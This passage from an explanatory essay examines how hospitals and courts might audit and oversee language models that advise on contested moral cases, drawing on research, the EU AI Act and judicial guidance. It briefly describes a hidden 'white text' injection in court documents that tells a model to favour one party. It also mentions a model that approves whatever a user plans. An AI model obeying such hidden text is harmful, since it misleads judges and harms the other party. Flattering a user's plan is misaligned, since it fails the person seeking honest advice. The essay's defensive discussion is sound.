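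If the model decides, nobody can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. A hospital could limit the model to questions that a legitimate authority has already settled with a rule, and let patients appeal to people who don't use the same model. The committee would decide grey cases. The model's confidence is a poor way to identify them, but Dillion and colleagues' results suggest that its estimate of how much people would disagree may work better.

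### An audit of 60 past cases

Before a hospital lets a model recommend anything, it can test the model on its committee's past cases. In this invented example, the committee has decided 60 cases, 40 unanimously and 20 with its members split. The model counts as agreeing with the committee when its verdict matches the majority's.

| | Cases | Model agreed | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
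| Unanimous | 40 | 39 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% |
| Split | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| All | 60 | 51 | 85% | 74% to 92% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where r is the share of agreements, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

interval = [r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The pooled figure of 85% is a poor guide to how the model performs on the cases where the committee would want help. It also depends on the mix of cases. With 50 unanimous cases and 10 split ones, the same model's expected score would be about 91%, even though it would be no better at either kind.

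On the split cases, the model agreed with the majority 60% of the time, and the interval includes the 50% expected by chance. Even so, 60% isn't necessarily a bad result. If the committee has five members and every split was three to two, the average member also voted with the majority in 60% of these cases. A model that agrees as often as a typical member might be useful to consult, but it would hardly be an authority on what the committee should do.

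The hospital will learn more from reading the eight disagreements than from counting them. In some, the model may have given the same reasons as the outvoted committee members. In others, it may have overlooked a note that the patient needed an interpreter. The one case where the model disagreed with a unanimous committee deserves the closest reading, because either the model or the whole committee missed something obvious.

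To narrow the interval to about ten points either side of 60%, the hospital would need to audit roughly 92 split cases, or about 280 cases in all if a third are split. Fine-tuning the model on past decisions or adding value profiles to its prompt might raise the 60%, but matching past votes more closely wouldn't necessarily improve its advice.

### Rewording, repeating and reading the answers

The hospital should also check whether the 12 agreements hold when the wording changes. For each split case, it could write four versions, varying whether the treatment is already under way and whether "yes" means treating the patient. With ten fresh conversations per version, the 20 cases would produce 800 replies.

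Suppose the model usually favours the same treatment in all four versions of 13 cases, and agrees with the committee in eight of those. The other four of the original 12 agreements therefore depended on the wording. In the remaining seven cases, where the favoured treatment changes with the wording, the hospital has no good reason to treat any single answer as the model's overall judgement.

Some changes of verdict may be reasonable, since some people see a moral difference between stopping a treatment and never starting it. Committee members should therefore write down in advance which differences ought to matter. The 800 replies show more precisely how the model treats these 20 cases, but they don't narrow the interval around 60%, since there are still only 20 cases.

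In a further run, the model should answer in its own words. Two people who don't know the committee's verdict can then record what each reply recommends, including "no clear recommendation" and "asks for more information". They can also compare its reasons with the minutes. Two readers are better than one because even careful readers disagree. When Kilov and colleagues asked people which of two answers handled a moral story better, an average of about 73% chose the more popular one.

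Readers should grade each skill separately, because a single overall grade would hide differences between them. On the stories with irrelevant detail, Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than lay people at picking out what mattered but better at naming what else it would need to know. Such a model might help draft questions for the man's family but be a poor choice for summarising his file.

Auditors should give the model the notes that existed before the committee met. Minutes written afterwards emphasise what the members found important and may hint at the verdict.

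### What published tests leave out

A hospital can't get most of this information from published research. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. The table shows how many papers tested each thing.

| What the researchers tested | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether verdicts matched a reference answer | 52 |
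| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| Cases found in real-world sources | 14 |
| Whether users could steer the model towards a different moral outlook | 13 |
| Whether verdicts were reasonable, whatever the reference answer | 10 |
| Whether the model recognised that it needed more information | 3 |
| Whether it could find the relevant facts in raw, unedited material | 1 |
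| Whether its stated reasons were the real basis of its verdict | 0 |

The largest gaps in the research are on the questions a hospital most needs answered, such as whether a model that lists considerations can find them in a messy file, and whether one that recommends a verdict can detect that a crucial fact is missing. The number of papers was doubling about every 14 months, and later studies have begun to fill some gaps, for example by testing whether irrelevant details change the features that models list.

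Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable rather than by whether they match a supposedly correct answer. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This suits grey cases much better than a score for agreement, but somebody still has to set the acceptable range. A hospital can take part of it from the law and its own policies, but these may not settle whether to switch off a ventilator against the wishes of the patient's daughter.

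Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu want certificates to cover separate skills too. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it* explains that they object to single benchmark scores and propose "badging" instead. A badge would certify a model for one skill, so that users and regulators could see its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers divide moral intelligence into expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency, but their experiment was an initial test of sensitivity alone.

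Badges could fit the four roles well. A hospital might require a badge for sensitivity before a model lists considerations, and also one for coherence before it recommends anything. But a badge is only as reliable as its test, and the survey suggests that few tests exist for several of these skills. A badge could also go out of date without anyone noticing, since Huang and Himmelreich both found that a model's answers had changed while its name stayed the same. The hospital would need to repeat its own audit from time to time, and whenever the supplier changes the model.

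### One model for a thousand cases

An audit at one hospital can't show what happens when every hospital uses the same model. Suppose 1,000 contested cases like the ventilator case arise across a country, and separate committees would continue treatment in 600 and stop it in 400. If the committees all followed one model that always recommends continuing, treatment would continue in all 1,000.

This could make treatment more equal if the 400 differ from the 600 only in who happened to sit on the committee. But the shared rule needs to come from someone with the authority to set it, and patients need to be able to read and challenge it. A model that applies a rule nobody chose would treat patients equally, but it might treat them all badly.

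The same uniformity is a drawback if the 400 cases differ in ways that should matter. Some patients may have told their wives that they never wanted to live on a machine, and a committee that knew the family would have found this out. A model that always recommends continuing treatment would then be treating different cases alike.

Uniform decisions can also be a loss when the cases are alike and nobody knows the right answer. If some hospitals stop treatment after three weeks and others wait for six, doctors can compare what happens to the patients and their families. If every hospital followed the same policy, a mistake would affect everyone and be harder to notice, and a family that asked another hospital for a second opinion would get the same answer.

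Using several companies' models would restore some variety, but it's unclear how much. Models from four companies mostly made the same choices in Hubbard and colleagues' tragic trade-offs, while leading models sometimes disagreed in Mitsuyama and colleagues' medical cases. Such variety would also make a patient's treatment depend on which company's model the hospital uses, which is no less arbitrary than depending on who sat on the committee.

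### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk uses of AI, including some in courts and health care, but they don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to these dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

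Two European Commission pages, *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services*, give examples of what counts as high-risk.

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | Yes |
| Finds the relevant law for a set of facts and suggests how it applies | Yes |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it doesn't address | Exempt |
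| Ranks people for a limited supply of home-care hours | Yes |
| Decides which emergency patients go first | Yes |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim to care benefits | Yes |
| Summarises medical reports for an official who must also review them | Exempt |

A system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. For example, an official who asks a system legal questions about a claim remains responsible for the decision, but the answers materially influence it, so the system is high-risk.

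The exemptions also don't follow the order of the four roles exactly. A model that checks a finished judgment for overlooked facts is exempt, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. A model that lists the relevant law before the judge has written anything may be high-risk, even though listing seems a smaller role than criticising. This makes sense because a list provided at the start can shape the whole judgment, rather than only add to it as a final check does.

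None of these examples concerns a hospital ethics committee. A system that ranked patients for kidneys would closely resemble the one that ranks people for home care, but a system that listed arguments about one man's ventilator has no obvious counterpart. The examples can't settle how such systems are classified. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, will not be binding even once final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

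The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These rules give little help to the son who asks a chatbot about his dying mother. The Act gives some oversight duties to "deployers", but the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so nobody is assigned to check the advice he receives.

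### Guidance for judges and doctors

Judges in England and Wales may use AI, but only in a supporting role. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long texts as one potentially useful task. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning. Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and must always read the underlying documents.

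In October 2026, the same body added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who had called ChatGPT "jolly useful" in 2023, issued it. The statement allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that it prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Having a model recommend who should win would also be hard to reconcile with the statement, because the judge's reasoning would then start from the model's answer.

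The 2025 guidance also describes how one side in a case could manipulate a court's model. A party could submit a document containing "white text", white letters on a white background that a computer reads but a person doesn't see, telling the model to favour its side. A judge who reads only the model's summary would have little chance of noticing, which is another reason to read the documents.

Canadian guidance has moved from warning judges about AI to encouraging them to use it within limits. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the October 2026 edition sorts examples into appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Individual judges typically needn't disclose that they used AI, just as they needn't disclose a law clerk's help, but courts must be open about which tools they use and how. The comparison with a clerk is reasonable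 for one judge but works less well if hundreds of judges consult the same model, because no clerk influences so many cases at once.

Quebec's courts adopted stricter-sounding guidelines in September 2026. Under them, generative AI can help with certain supporting tasks but can't replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

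Guidance for doctors also leaves responsibility with the professional. *Шесть правил безопасного использования ИИ в работе врача* (Бахарев, 2026), a Russian newspaper article, summarises six rules published in the medical journal BMJ. Under these rules, doctors are responsible for errors made with AI, so they should understand what a system can do and check that their institution has approved it. A system built to detect diabetes, for example, shouldn't be used for anything else. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) calls for any use of AI to rest on clinical integrity and professionalism.

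A doctor who is responsible for a decision has a reason to check a model's answer, but a diagnosis is much easier to check than a moral recommendation. A scan or a blood test may show that a diagnosis was wrong, while no test will show whether the committee should have sided with the wife or the daughter.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own rules for how their models should handle contested questions. These rules matter most to people like the son, who have no committee to consult. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with very different views. It says that where informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should by default give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinion. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model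 Spec ask models to describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

Both sets of rules are better suited to a model that lists considerations than to one that recommends a decision. They also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. A model can give both sides of an abstract question about assisted dying and still approve of whatever the son says he plans to do. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust some of its defaults, so a hospital should test the product it is buying rather than rely on the published rules.

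### Whether human review corrects a model or adopts its answer

All these rules depend on people disagreeing with a model when they should. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to make them do so. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer who knows about over-reliance may still approve a recommendation because they have 30 more cases to get through that morning.

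If reviewers respond to advice as the participants in Landes and colleagues' experiments did, they will reject obvious nonsense but adopt much of what merely sounds acceptable. Their review would then be weak protection, in grey cases, against a model that consistently favours one side. But those participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions. A judge or doctor who is accountable for the result might resist the advice more, or less when short of time.

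*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that reviewers are able to override the model, but an experiment is needed to show whether they do so when they should.

A group of hospitals could use a training exercise to measure how far panels adopt a model's recommendation. All the panels would consider the same past case, but half would receive a recommendation to continue treatment and the other half a recommendation to stop, with equally good arguments. If 70% of the first half and 45% of the second chose to continue, the recommendation would have shifted verdicts by 25 percentage points. The hospitals could measure this shift without deciding which answer is right.

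The hospitals could measure correction by planting a clear mistake, such as a recommendation that overlooks a signed statement of the patient's wishes, and counting how many panels notice. Panels that notice might still follow the model in cases where there is no mistake to find.

Even if committees followed a shared model's advice only some of the time, their decisions would vary much less. Suppose committees would have stopped treatment in 400 of 1,000 cases, but they follow the model's advice to continue in 300 of those 400. People would still make every decision, but treatment would stop in only 100 cases.

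To find out whether committee members defer to a model, a hospital can have them record their votes before they see its recommendation, then compare these with their final votes. Counting how often the committee overrides the model isn't enough, because few overrides could mean that members gave way to the model or that they already agreed with it.
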